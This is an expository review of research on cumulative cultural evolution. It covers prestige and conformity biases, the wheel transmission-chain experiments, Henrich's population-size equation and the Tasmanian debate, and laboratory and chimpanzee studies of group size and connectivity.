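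**Prestige.** Many sea creatures that Fijians eat contain toxins, which are particularly dangerous during pregnancy. Local taboos reduce fish poisoning by forbidding pregnant and nursing women to eat these species. Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich's study of how women acquire the taboos indicates that they learn selectively from prestigious women. The women share the taboos but explain them quite differently. Children as young as three or four also prefer to learn from people others pay attention to.

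Newcomers can use prestige to find skilled people to copy, because skilled people tend to attract followers. But this works only if some of the earlier followers judged skill for themselves. Egozi and Ram modelled learners who take turns choosing a role model, based on each role model's success and how many people have already copied them. If all learners give success the same weight, however small, a role model's average number of copiers depends only on success. Prestige makes the outcome more random, since a role model who gets a few early followers by luck will attract more. Egozi and Ram therefore compare success bias to natural selection, and prestige bias to genetic drift, which is random change in how common gene variants are. Prestige also speeds up change, whether good or bad.

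Researchers use "conformity" to mean copying a common behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict. For example, if 60% of table-tennis players hold the paddle a certain way and 80% of learners adopt that grip, the learners are conforming. Conformity is often sensible because learning tends to make useful behaviour common. But it also makes new behaviours less likely to spread. The young Greenlanders, for example, would have ignored Reimer's plate if they had followed the majority.

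### How copying spreads useless and harmful practices

People who copy practices they can't evaluate will sometimes copy bad ones. Boyd and colleagues see this as a built-in trade-off. To benefit from a practice such as leaching manioc, people must follow custom even when they think they could skip a step. The same readiness to follow custom will lead them to adopt any common practice that isn't obviously false or harmful.

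Success and prestige can mislead learners, who don't know which of a person's habits matter. People may copy how a great fisherman plants yams, and advertisers pay basketball players to promote underwear. Prestige can also reinforce itself. If people admire those who take great risks, they may copy both the risk-taking and the admiration for it, which raises the rewards for still greater risks. Biologists use a similar runaway process to explain some extravagant ornaments in animals. Boyd and colleagues suggest that runaway prestige may explain why some people risk their lives climbing icy peaks or live in celibate seclusion.

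False beliefs can also spread without any admired person to promote them. Griffiths and colleagues showed a volunteer 50 pairs of numbers, then gave the volunteer 50 first numbers and asked for the second number to go with each. The next volunteer learned from those answers, and so on through a chain of nine people. When plotted, the starting pairs formed a straight line in some chains, a curve in others and a random scatter in the rest. By the fifth person, every chain had produced a rising straight line. People slightly prefer to see straight lines, and with repeated copying that preference had overridden the original pattern. Boyd and colleagues think the same process may help spread false beliefs outside the laboratory, and they cite a similar explanation for why ghost stories are so widespread.

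A widespread custom is therefore not necessarily useful, and neither is a widespread gene. A severe inherited vision disorder became common on the Pacific island of Pingelap because a chief's family carried the gene and their social position helped them survive the aftermath of a typhoon. Boyd and colleagues argue that researchers need separate evidence of what a practice does before they call it an adaptation. Researchers have such evidence for traditional bows because modern bow makers, some of them engineers, have rebuilt and tested the old designs.

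## Must anyone understand a tool for it to improve?

The young hunters who lowered Reimer's plate may have improved the kayak without knowing why the change helped, but nobody can now check what they understood. In a laboratory, researchers can follow a design as it changes and question each person who works on it. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi did this in Lille with French students who worked on a wheel.

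### A wheel that got faster

The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible arrangements. The students tried to make it roll down a sloping track about a metre long as fast as possible. Its speed depends on how easily it spins and where its centre of mass starts. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, but weights further out at the top and on the downhill side give it a better start, because its centre of mass then begins high and ahead of the axle. The best design is a compromise between the two.

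The students worked alone, in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and every student after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for fast wheels and for the next student's results, so they had a reason to pass on good designs. Each student then looked at pictures of ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

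By their last attempt, the first students in the 14 chains had reached an average of 124 metres an hour, and the fifth students had reached 146. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. But the average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, compared with 3.3 for pure guessing.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next one to read. Speed rose at a similar rate, and understanding again barely changed, though fifth students who had inherited a theory did slightly better on the test than those who had not. Of the 56 inherited theories, only 6 covered both factors, 32 covered one, and 18 were irrelevant.

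Students who inherited half a theory understood the factor it covered better and the other factor worse. Those who read that weights should sit near the axle built compact, balanced wheels, and did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited the other half of the theory showed the opposite pattern. The theories seem to have had this effect by narrowing what students tried, because students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge.

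However, the students had some intuition about which designs would work. Their wheels tended to have the centre of mass in the middle or towards the top on the downhill side, as good designs do, and Derex and colleagues accepted that such intuitions sped up the improvement. The experiment therefore indicates that a design can improve while its makers' understanding stays the same, but some of that improvement may have come from what they already understood.

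### A replication with the opposite result

The psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon were writing a paper in defence of reasoning when they read about the wheel experiment. They report in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer in the test. A student who expected the three answers to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, and been wrong each time. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their experiment, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

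Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. The three versions differed in several ways:

| | Lille | Lyon | Gothenburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding | 10 pairs, with a "no difference" option | Two new 24-question tests without that option | The 10 Lille pairs without that option |
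| Payment for fast wheels | Yes | No | No |
| Chains | Single-sex | Mixed | Mixed |
| Top speed (metres an hour) | 154 | 230 | 210 |
| Understanding along the chain | Flat | Rose | Test scores rose slightly; written theories improved until the fifth person |

The "no difference" option would have lowered scores at every position in the chain, so it does not by itself explain why they did not rise. It could have hidden a small rise by adding noise, or if later students, who had mostly seen fast wheels with similar speeds, chose it more often. But when Högberg and colleagues removed the option and kept the same ten pairs, scores still rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The new questions in Lyon therefore probably mattered more than the missing option. The Lyon wheel was also much faster, which may have made the effect of each weight easier to see.

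Högberg and colleagues blame the test, because participants practise building wheels but are then tested on comparing wheels that others have designed. Högberg's team also graded participants' written theories for accuracy. These did improve from the first person to the fourth, and better theories went with faster wheels. But each person had read the previous person's theory, so some may have repeated a good explanation without understanding it much better.

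Their broader criticism is that all three versions measure behaviour, not the thinking behind it. Participants moved weights on a screen, and in Gothenburg they often didn't notice at first that a real wheel was in front of them. They had also learned basic physics at school. A hunter, by contrast, handles bows from childhood and depends on them for food. This criticism weakens both earlier results, because neither a rising test score nor a flat one reliably shows what people were thinking.

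### Taking away the chance to reason

Even with a perfect test, understanding could rise with performance without causing it. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex addressed this by controlling how much people could reason. They recruited 900 people online and put them in chains of five. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others saw only four sliders, with the same payments as the matching wheel settings. A third group had sliders whose payments the researchers had shuffled at random, so participants could not work out by reasoning which untried settings would pay well.

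Payments rose along the chains in every group. With shuffled payments, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment and 1 penny in the second, out of a maximum of 40 pence per attempt. The only way to improve was to try things and keep what happened to work, so the increase is strong evidence that a design can improve without anyone understanding it.

Reasoning still helped. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed the wheel's physics earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with shuffled payments. Part of this gap may have been luck, because people like symmetrical settings and these happened to pay well. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with a lopsided wheel that had to roll slowly, so symmetry no longer helped. The gap shrank to about 4 pence, most of it from the first three generations. A rough idea of which way to move the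 sliders helps when the design is poor, but improving a design that is already close to the best takes precise predictions, which people could not make.

These participants received an exact score after every attempt, and the same setting always gave the same score. People who prepare nardoo or manioc get much worse feedback, so trial and error should be slower for them, and a correct explanation would be more useful if anyone had one.

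### Bow makers and food taboos

The anthropologists Jacob Harris, Brian Wood and Robert Boyd looked among the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, for the kind of expert bow maker that Pinker's theory allows for. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own as early as age three. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow took more strength to draw, or if the string sat further from the bow. The team compared the answers with experimental and engineering research.

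The bow makers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men did not know measurably more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert in how bows work. This supports the claim by Boyd and colleagues that even skilled makers lack a full causal understanding of their tools.

But interviews can miss practical knowledge that people can't put into words. The study also concerns people who make an existing design, so it does not rule out that someone long ago understood why a feature worked, and that later makers kept the feature but lost the explanation.

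The Fijian fish taboos fit the same pattern, because women who share the taboos explain them differently. If people had passed on the reasons along with the rules, we would expect the explanations to agree about as well as the taboos do.

Not everyone accepts that traditional practices spread this way. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes an alternative in which people hand down reasons along with techniques and improve both. In its hypothetical example, arrow makers believe that hawk feathers work best because hawks fly fast. Then someone realises that the feathers work because they form a helical shape on the arrow, and that twisted turkey feathers, which are more plentiful, would work even better. Copying alone would be unlikely to suggest the new material. The theories passed on in the Lille experiment did not help in this way, but participants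 had only 340 characters to explain them and could not talk to their successors, whereas a real teacher can demonstrate and answer questions.

How much a learner can understand also depends on the tool. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which people made baskets and concludes that causal reasoning helped them plan and refine their designs. Someone who finds a simple tool next to the remains of a meal can often work out how to make one. They would be less likely to work out how to make a sinew-backed bow, but the earliest human tools were probably much simpler.

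### Is there a special ability to reason about tools?

In 2020 Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud argued that researchers give social learning too much credit. In their view, the main driver of cumulative technology is "technical reasoning", a largely non-verbal ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply the lessons to new situations. They regard this ability as specialised for the physical world, unlike the general reasoning ability that Pinker and other supporters of the cognitive niche have in mind.

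On this account, a learner who watches a toolmaker works out what the tool has to do and reconstructs the technique, rather than simply reproducing the movements. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) offers this as a reason why different people would converge on good solutions. Osiurak and two other colleagues went further in *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning*, concluding from research on tool use that people need causal understanding even to reproduce what someone else does with a tool.

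Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, agree that people reason in complex ways but object that the technical reasoning theory leaves out the time and energy people would need to acquire skills without special abilities for learning from others. The philosophers Ross Pain and Rachael Brown are more sympathetic to the theory and keep technical reasoning at the centre of their account. But they find it implausible that only humans have it, or that cumulative technology could not arise without it.

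In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, the psychologist Heyes asks whether technical reasoning is distinct from ordinary thinking about physical objects. If it isn't, the research shows only that people in today's Western societies tend to think when they use tools or watch others use them. Brain scans that link tool use to particular regions don't settle the question, because a specialised region can carry out a general process. The slider experiments favour the view that technical reasoning is ordinary thinking, since people who watched the wheel did no better than people who saw only sliders with the same payments.

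Heyes also criticises supporters of copying for defining it by its result, behaviour that matches someone else's, and saying little about what happens in the copier's mind. The amount of reasoning involved may vary between societies. Heyes cites a study in which children in Vanuatu copied steps with no practical effect more faithfully than American children did.

### When blind copying pays

A learner who could understand a tool might still do better to copy it. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, using a computer tournament in which entrants submitted 51 strategies for simulated agents. Each turn, an agent could use a behaviour it knew, refine one, discover a new one or copy another agent. Agents earned rewards only by using a behaviour, so they earned nothing on turns spent learning or refining.

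All agents were better off in a population with highly refined behaviours, but those who did the refining usually did worse than those who did not. As in Rogers' model, others could copy the improvements without doing the work. Under the best strategies, agents refined only when the gain was likely to exceed the earnings they lost. Under one of these strategies, they waited until they were old and had few turns left in which to earn.

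Once behaviours were highly refined, a much simpler strategy could spread among the agents refining them. Its agents copied one behaviour from a random individual and used it for the rest of their lives. This worked because almost any behaviour they copied was better than what they could discover alone. In populations with little refinement, the strategy did badly because most of the behaviours it copied were poor. The winning entry adapted to both situations, and stopped refining when it estimated that the behaviours around it were already highly refined.

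The success of blind copying in the simulated tournament may help to explain why people copy so trustingly. But refining a behaviour always succeeded in the simulation, so we can't learn from it whether a refiner needs to understand the tool. Blind copying worked only because other agents had already refined the behaviours being copied. Populations also lost most of their variety as they converged on a few refined behaviours. This loss would have mattered if agents had been able to combine different behaviours into something new, as real toolmakers do.

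### What is still in dispute

The two sides disagree less than they once did. Harris considers the cognitive and cultural hypotheses compatible, and the experiments by Saral and colleagues support part of each. A design can improve without anyone understanding it, and even partial understanding speeds up early progress.

Researchers still disagree about whether copying a technique requires some understanding of it. The slider experiments can't resolve this, because anyone can copy four numbers without understanding them, whereas a person learning to lash sinew to a bow may need to grasp what the lashing is for. In all the wheel and slider experiments, participants also start with an existing design and adjust it. Inventing a new kind of tool often means giving an old device a new purpose or combining ideas from different fields, as Reimer did when he put a ship's rudder on a kayak. Saral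 and colleagues suggest that this may take more reasoning than adjusting a design. Once a design is close to its best version, they expect progress to depend mostly on chance improvements, which larger and better-connected groups are more likely to find and keep.

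## Do larger and better-connected populations have more complex technology?

Larger populations are more likely to produce chance improvements. They may also be better at keeping the skills they already have, because people seldom copy a difficult skill perfectly, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who can make up for the losses. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, combined these ideas in an equation and used it to explain why Tasmania's Aboriginal people had the simplest toolkit of any known society when Europeans reached them. Researchers still disagree about whether the equation describes real populations.

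### How copying errors and population size interact

Suppose the adults of a community make fish hooks, some better than others, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best hook maker. Most learners end up worse than the person they copy, because they see the hook and some of the movements but have to guess the rest. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works. The following generation copies the best of these learners.

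Average skill at making hooks rises from one generation to the next if the gap between the best maker and the average adult is larger than the gap between the best maker and the average learner. Larger populations have an advantage because the best of many people is likely to be further above the average than the best of a few.

Henrich's equation uses three quantities:

- ***N*, the effective cultural population.** This is the number of people who actually share information about the skill, which can differ greatly from the number in a census.
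- **α, the copying loss.** This is the gap between the best person's skill and the most common result among learners.
- **β, the spread.** This measures how much learners' results vary.

He assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of *N* people is then on average β ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average learner falls short of the best person by α − εβ, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The shortfall is a little less than α because the long tail pulls the average above the most common result. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

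Δ*z* = β ln *N* − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

For a hard skill, let α be 9 and β be 1, in arbitrary units. The average learner ends up 8.42 units below the best person of the previous generation. In a population of 4,000, that person was 8.29 units above the average, so average skill falls by about 0.13 per generation. In a population of 10,000, the lead is 9.21 units and average skill rises by about 0.79. The break-even population is about 4,550. (Henrich's text describes 4,000 as just large enough for such a skill, but his equation puts it just below the threshold.)

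Only about one learner in 8,100 surpasses the best person of the previous generation. In a community of 800, this happens about once in ten generations, and in the other nine the standard that people copy gets worse.

*Model 9*, another of Mesoudi's tutorials, compares this skill with an easier one for which α is 7. The equation gives the following changes in average skill per generation:

| Effective population | Easier skill (α = 7) | Harder skill (α = 9) |
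|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −1.74 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |
| 100,000 | +5.09 | +3.09 |

If a population shrinks from 10,000 to 800, its members get worse at a skill that is hard to copy but keep improving slowly at an easier one. A small population should therefore lose only the skills that are hardest to copy.

In the equation as written, skill can rise or fall forever. Mesoudi suggests making α increase with a skill's complexity, since complex skills are harder to copy. Skill then stops improving when the copying loss cancels the gain, and it levels off at a higher point in larger populations.

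### Better learners or more of them

The change in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of *N*, so every tenfold increase in population adds the same amount to it, 2.3β. Going from 100 people to 1,000 helps as much as going from one million to ten million. A population could get the same gain without growing if its members lost 2.3β less skill when they copied. In the worked example, that means reducing α from 9 to 6.7.

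Fairly small differences in learning can therefore offset large differences in population. If α is 7, the break-even population is only about 620, but if α is 12, it is about 91,000. The spread of results, β, also matters a lot, because the break-even population depends on the ratio of α to β. If β doubled to 2 while α stayed at 9, about 51 people could maintain the skill. Varied attempts help this much because everyone in the model copies the best result and failures do no harm. In reality, failures can be harmful, as when a hunter tries out an odd kayak in the Arctic.

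A supporter of the cognitive niche could use these numbers to argue that if cleverer people copy more accurately, or come up with more promising variations, a modest gain in intelligence can have the same effect as an enormous gain in population. But α and β also depend on the tool and on how people teach. A patient teacher or a written manual reduces copying loss without making anybody cleverer. Populations can also grow enormously, and going from 800 people to eight billion adds about 16β. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. His equation can show how large a change in population would match a given change in learning ability, but it can't establish which of the two did more to make humans successful.

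### Did Tasmanians lose complex skills?

People walked from Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and isolated the Tasmanians behind a strait 200 km wide. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, with around 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich leaves out children, older people and the sex that did not practise a given skill, and estimates that *N* for a typical Tasmanian skill was about 800.

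The archaeological record suggests that some of this simplicity was new. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island by about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Over the same period, their stone tools became somewhat finer. This fits Henrich's account if stone tools were easier to copy than the tools that disappeared.

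Some archaeologists have argued instead that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because these were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in an even colder climate at the southern tip of South America and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, barbed harpoons, fishing nets and good canoes. They were also at least twice as numerous and had contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, an isolated people on two tropical islands off northern Australia, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging societies. These comparisons make climate a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though Fuegians and Tasmanians differed in many other ways.

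Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether Tasmanians lost any complex skill. They say that bone points are the only artefacts we know Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets, building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, mining ochre, and performing many songs and dances. If their population had become too small to maintain difficult skills, those skills should have disappeared before bone points did.

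This is the most damaging part of the critique. The best available answer is that bone tools may have been used in a more difficult craft. Wear marks suggest that people used some of them to make fitted clothing, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore only wallaby skins slung over their shoulders. People might have stopped making a simple tool because they had forgotten the sewing it was used for. Vaesen and colleagues also call the Tasmanian canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water.

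Tasmanians may also never have fished. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has proposed that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich accepts that possibility but replies that never developing fishing would be just as puzzling. However, if Tasmanians never had boomerangs, spear-throwers or fish hooks, isolation may have hurt them by keeping out mainland inventions. That would be evidence for the value of contact, but not for the slow loss of skill that Henrich's equation describes.

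Henrich, Boyd and colleagues' 2016 reply to the critique, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, leaves Tasmania for a separate paper and says that little in the theory depends on this one case. That retreat seems sensible, given the doubts about what technology Tasmanians had and when they lost it.

### Losses in other small populations

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, the group that went some forty years without kayaks, lost important tools much faster. After an epidemic in the nineteenth century, none of them could make kayaks, bows or fish spears. Many must have remembered kayaks, and they had good reason to want them, but nobody built one that worked well enough to revive kayak-making. Around 1862, Inuit migrants from what is now Arctic Canada showed them how to make all three tools again.

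This case is good evidence that a small, isolated group can lose valuable knowledge and fail to reinvent it. The epidemic killed the experts before enough younger people had learned from them, so the loss was sudden, unlike the slow decay that Henrich modelled. Chance played a part as well as size, though a large population would have had other kayak makers elsewhere. The case also shows that a group may need only a little contact to recover lost skills, since a few migrants were enough to bring these back.

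Henrich argues that chance alone cannot explain Tasmania's losses, because people who lose a simple and useful practice by accident should eventually rediscover it. In his model they may rediscover it many times and still lose it, because too few learners can match whoever had the idea. He also cites the Torres Islands in Vanuatu, whose people must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century they had only bamboo catamarans too flimsy to leave the island group. They still had suitable timber and, living on islands, presumably still needed canoes. But Henrich concedes that the records are too sparse to favour any particular model of the loss.

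### Do people copy the best?

In Henrich's equation, every learner identifies and copies the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues object that real people don't learn this way, and that Henrich's result depends on this assumption. In simulations where people copied only their parents or followed the majority, population size made no difference to skill. When people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues cite field research in which people in small societies said they had learned mostly from their parents.

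Henrich had already considered the case where people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then *p* times what it is when people always copy the best person, so skill rises or falls more slowly, but the break-even population stays the same. This version ignores errors in copying parents, so a real population would probably need to be somewhat larger to break even.

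In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas published a model with a more realistic learning process. Learners first copy a parent, then have a chance to improve by learning from someone else, and they are more likely to choose a more skilled person. Larger populations still became more skilled, as did populations whose subgroups exchanged more migrants.

Henrich and colleagues argue that field research supports this two-stage process. The Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin, report learning most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from respected shamans. The Aka have also adopted the crossbow, which its first users could not have learned about from their parents. Among the Khanty of Siberia, fathers teach sons to make skis. But when snowmobiles put too much strain on the traditional sledge, one man borrowed features from Russian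 horse-drawn sledges, and other Khanty communities adopted his design. Self-reports can also mislead. In another Congo Basin study, people's answers suggested that food taboos came from parents, but adults' actual taboos no longer matched their parents'.

The reply is convincing on this point. The link between population size and skill requires only that people sometimes seek out experts, and they clearly do, especially for difficult work where skill varies widely. Researchers know far less about the size of α and β. Adrian Bell estimated both from women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. Their results followed a Gumbel distribution, and the estimates implied that the skill could easily decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact and reconstructed it from an old museum specimen. This is only one craft, but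 few other researchers have tried to measure the quantities the argument depends on.

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people can respond to a loss of skill by practising more, trading for what they need or accepting a worse result. For example, if an epidemic reduces a village's daily net catch from 100 fish to 90, the village also has fewer people to feed and may see no reason to give up nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that many tools stop working altogether when one part fails, as a bow does without a good string. Both arguments are correct for some tools, so it is difficult to predict from a drop in average skill when a technology will disappear.

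### Comparing toolkits across societies

Most researchers who test the theory on real societies measure technological complexity with a method by the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt, who counted the kinds of tool that people used to get food and the distinct parts of each. Henrich's equation, however, is about how hard a skill is to copy, and other scholars define complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on each other. Vaesen and colleagues object that the link with population size does not hold for all these definitions. Henrich and colleagues reply that a count of parts is a reasonable proxy for how hard a tool is to copy, and that Collard, one of the critics, used the same counts in studies on which the critique relies. The measure is crude, since a tool in one piece can be hard to make well. But if it is too crude to use, the studies that used it and found no link with population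 size have to be set aside along with those that found one.

The best-known positive result comes from Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, who compared the fishing tools of ten societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tool and more complex ones. Malekula, at the low extreme, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, at the high extreme, had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people but between five and six times as many kinds of tool, a slow increase consistent with a logarithmic relationship. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact between groups, but ten societies are a small sample.

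Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relationship among 45 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. But Vaesen and colleagues listed eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only this study and the earlier one had positive results. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk (the danger that food sources will fail). One linked them to both risk and how often people moved camp, and one attributed a change in technology to ecological and demographic conditions other than population size. Neither positive study separated population size from specialisation, which tends to increase with it.

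Henrich and colleagues think most of the negative studies counted the wrong people by treating connected groups as separate populations. One study of western North America counted nine Shoshone and four Paiute groups separately, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. In northern California, the Hupa, Karok and Yurok used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this with counting the tools used in different American cities. They say nobody would expect larger cities to use more kinds of tools, because every city can get the same technology.

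The population figures were also unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the figures used in the negative studies for 15 groups in California with those in an older review of census data, and only one matched. The North Foothills Yokuts, for example, numbered 360 in one source and 3,900 in the other. Random errors this large can hide a real relationship. Several of the negative studies also reused much of the same data, so they are not independent tests.

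These faults make the six negative results much weaker evidence against the theory than the tally suggests, but the results still do not support it. If researchers could enlarge a group's effective population whenever its tools were more complex than expected, no comparison could count against Henrich's equation. A fair test would measure contact between groups before counting their tools. Kline and Boyd came closest to this by considering contact between islands as well as their populations.

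Henrich and colleagues also point to evidence beyond toolmaking. Polynesian languages with more speakers gain new words faster and lose old ones more slowly. Large cities produce a disproportionate number of patents, although they also attract inventive people. Vaesen and colleagues replied in *The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings* that they were not persuaded.

The two sides also disagree about whether population growth caused a much older change. At the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, more than 40,000 years ago, ornaments, art and more elaborate tools became common in Europe. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to estimate when other regions reached the population density that Europe had then, and found that similar changes happened at about those times in some of them. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer estimates in which the population was shrinking in Africa, and at its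 lowest point in Europe, when complex technology appeared in each. But with these methods it is hard to separate the size of a population from how divided it is. Isolated subgroups preserve genetic differences, so a divided population looks larger than it was and a well-connected one looks smaller. Powell's team tried to avoid the problem by relying only on regions where people had mixed, but the genetic estimates are still too uncertain to settle the question.

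### What happens in laboratory groups

Experimenters can decide who learns from whom, so they don't have to guess the effective population. Derex and three colleagues did this in 2013 with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people playing a computer game. Players could make an arrowhead, which was simple and earned little, or a fishing net, which was complicated and earned more but was easier to get wrong. Everyone first saw a demonstration of both. Players could see how well the others in their group had done and choose whom to copy.

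Small groups were much more likely to give up the net and never recover it, while larger groups more often kept both tools and improved them. This reproduces on a small scale the loss that Henrich proposed for Tasmania. Players did not always copy the best person, so the effect doesn't depend on assuming that they do.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had chains of participants learn hard tasks, such as tying complicated knots. Each newcomer learned from either one member of the previous generation or five, and the chains with five models did markedly better. A learner with five models can copy the best one or take a different step from each, instead of inheriting one person's mistakes. The number of people in each generation changed along with the number of models, so the result is as much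 about access to other people's knowledge as about population size.

Other experiments have found no benefit from larger groups. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen saw no effect of group size in 2010, which Henrich and colleagues attributed to an easy task. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) describes a large experiment in which people made paper planes and tried to improve on those of earlier participants. Flight distance improved most in the smaller populations, the opposite of what Henrich's equation predicts.

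The ease of the task does not explain the small groups' lead. In Henrich's equation, a larger population speeds up improvement in easy skills as well as hard ones, so an easy task could at most remove the large groups' advantage once everyone's planes were about as good as they could be. One possible explanation is that people with several planes to study look less closely at the best one, so that copying loss rises with the number of models. The equation holds α fixed as *N* grows, which may be wrong when people have limited time and attention.

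These experiments use very small groups, and the logarithm makes it hard to know how far the results apply to whole societies. Going from 2 people to 16 adds 2.1β, the same as going from 4,000 to 32,000. If the equation is correct, adding a few people should help a tiny group a great deal but make almost no difference to a large society. The experiments therefore support the claim that group size can matter, but they give little evidence of how much a large population gains from growing larger.

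### Why some separation can help

More contact gives people more examples to learn from, but it can also lead everyone to do the same thing. Suppose several camps are trying to build a better bow. One camp works on the shape of the wood and another on the sinew lashing, and the best bow combines a particular shape with a particular lashing. If the camps can all see each other's bows from the start, they may all copy the one that is ahead that year, and nobody will develop the other feature far enough to be worth combining. If the camps rarely meet, each can develop its own design before they exchange ideas.

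In 2016, Derex and Boyd tested the effect of connectedness by having groups of players mix ingredients to find a cure for an imaginary virus. Players could make progress along two separate lines, but had to combine the results of both to get the best remedies. In fully connected groups, everyone tended to follow the line that looked better early on. Groups whose members had only partial contact with one another kept more variety and found better remedies.

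The experimenters designed the task to require two lines of work, so the experiment shows that partial connection can be better, but not how often it is. When there is only one good direction for improvement, as in Fisher's argument about small changes, full connection should work at least as well because good results reach everyone faster. The ship's rudder and the kayak keel suggest that real technologies often need ideas from different places, but nobody knows what share of them do.

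Separation can also slow improvement or cause skills to decline, as Henrich's equation illustrates. For the hard skill in the worked example, 10,000 connected people improve by 0.79 per generation. Two isolated groups of 5,000 would each improve by only 0.09, and four isolated groups of 2,500 would each decline by 0.60. A population therefore has to be divided enough to develop different ideas while exchanging enough people and knowledge to avoid losing skills. In a model published in 2018, Derex, Perreault and Boyd found that culture accumulated fastest at intermediate levels of division.

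The best amount of contact may also depend on what people are trying to learn. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* models individuals who can either learn new skills or improve the ones they have. When success depends on having many skills, sparse networks evolve, and different people know different things. When it depends on mastering a few, dense networks evolve, and everyone becomes expert at the same things. Network structure could therefore explain some of the conflict between studies of group size, since 16 people who all copy each other and 16 people split into four loosely linked camps count as the same size. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work, lists both larger groups and partially connected ones as conditions that favour cumulative culture.

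### Chimpanzees and their neighbours

Chimpanzees, whose culture is much simpler than ours, offer a comparison. Young females usually leave their birth community to join another, and they may take techniques with them. Lind and Lindenfors (2010), in *The Number of Cultural Traits Is Correlated with Female Group Size*, found that communities with more females had more recorded cultural traits, but found no such correlation for males. Females also use tools more often than males and spend more time with the young, so the correlation doesn't establish how communities acquired the traits.

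Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, used genetic evidence to trace past migration among chimpanzees. Some chimpanzees use several tools in sequence to get food, while others use only one or two of those tools. According to the University of Zurich's account of the study, sites with a complete set of tools had exchanged females in the past with sites that had a simpler version. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees developed the complex sets by adding to simpler ones, with some steps happening in different places.

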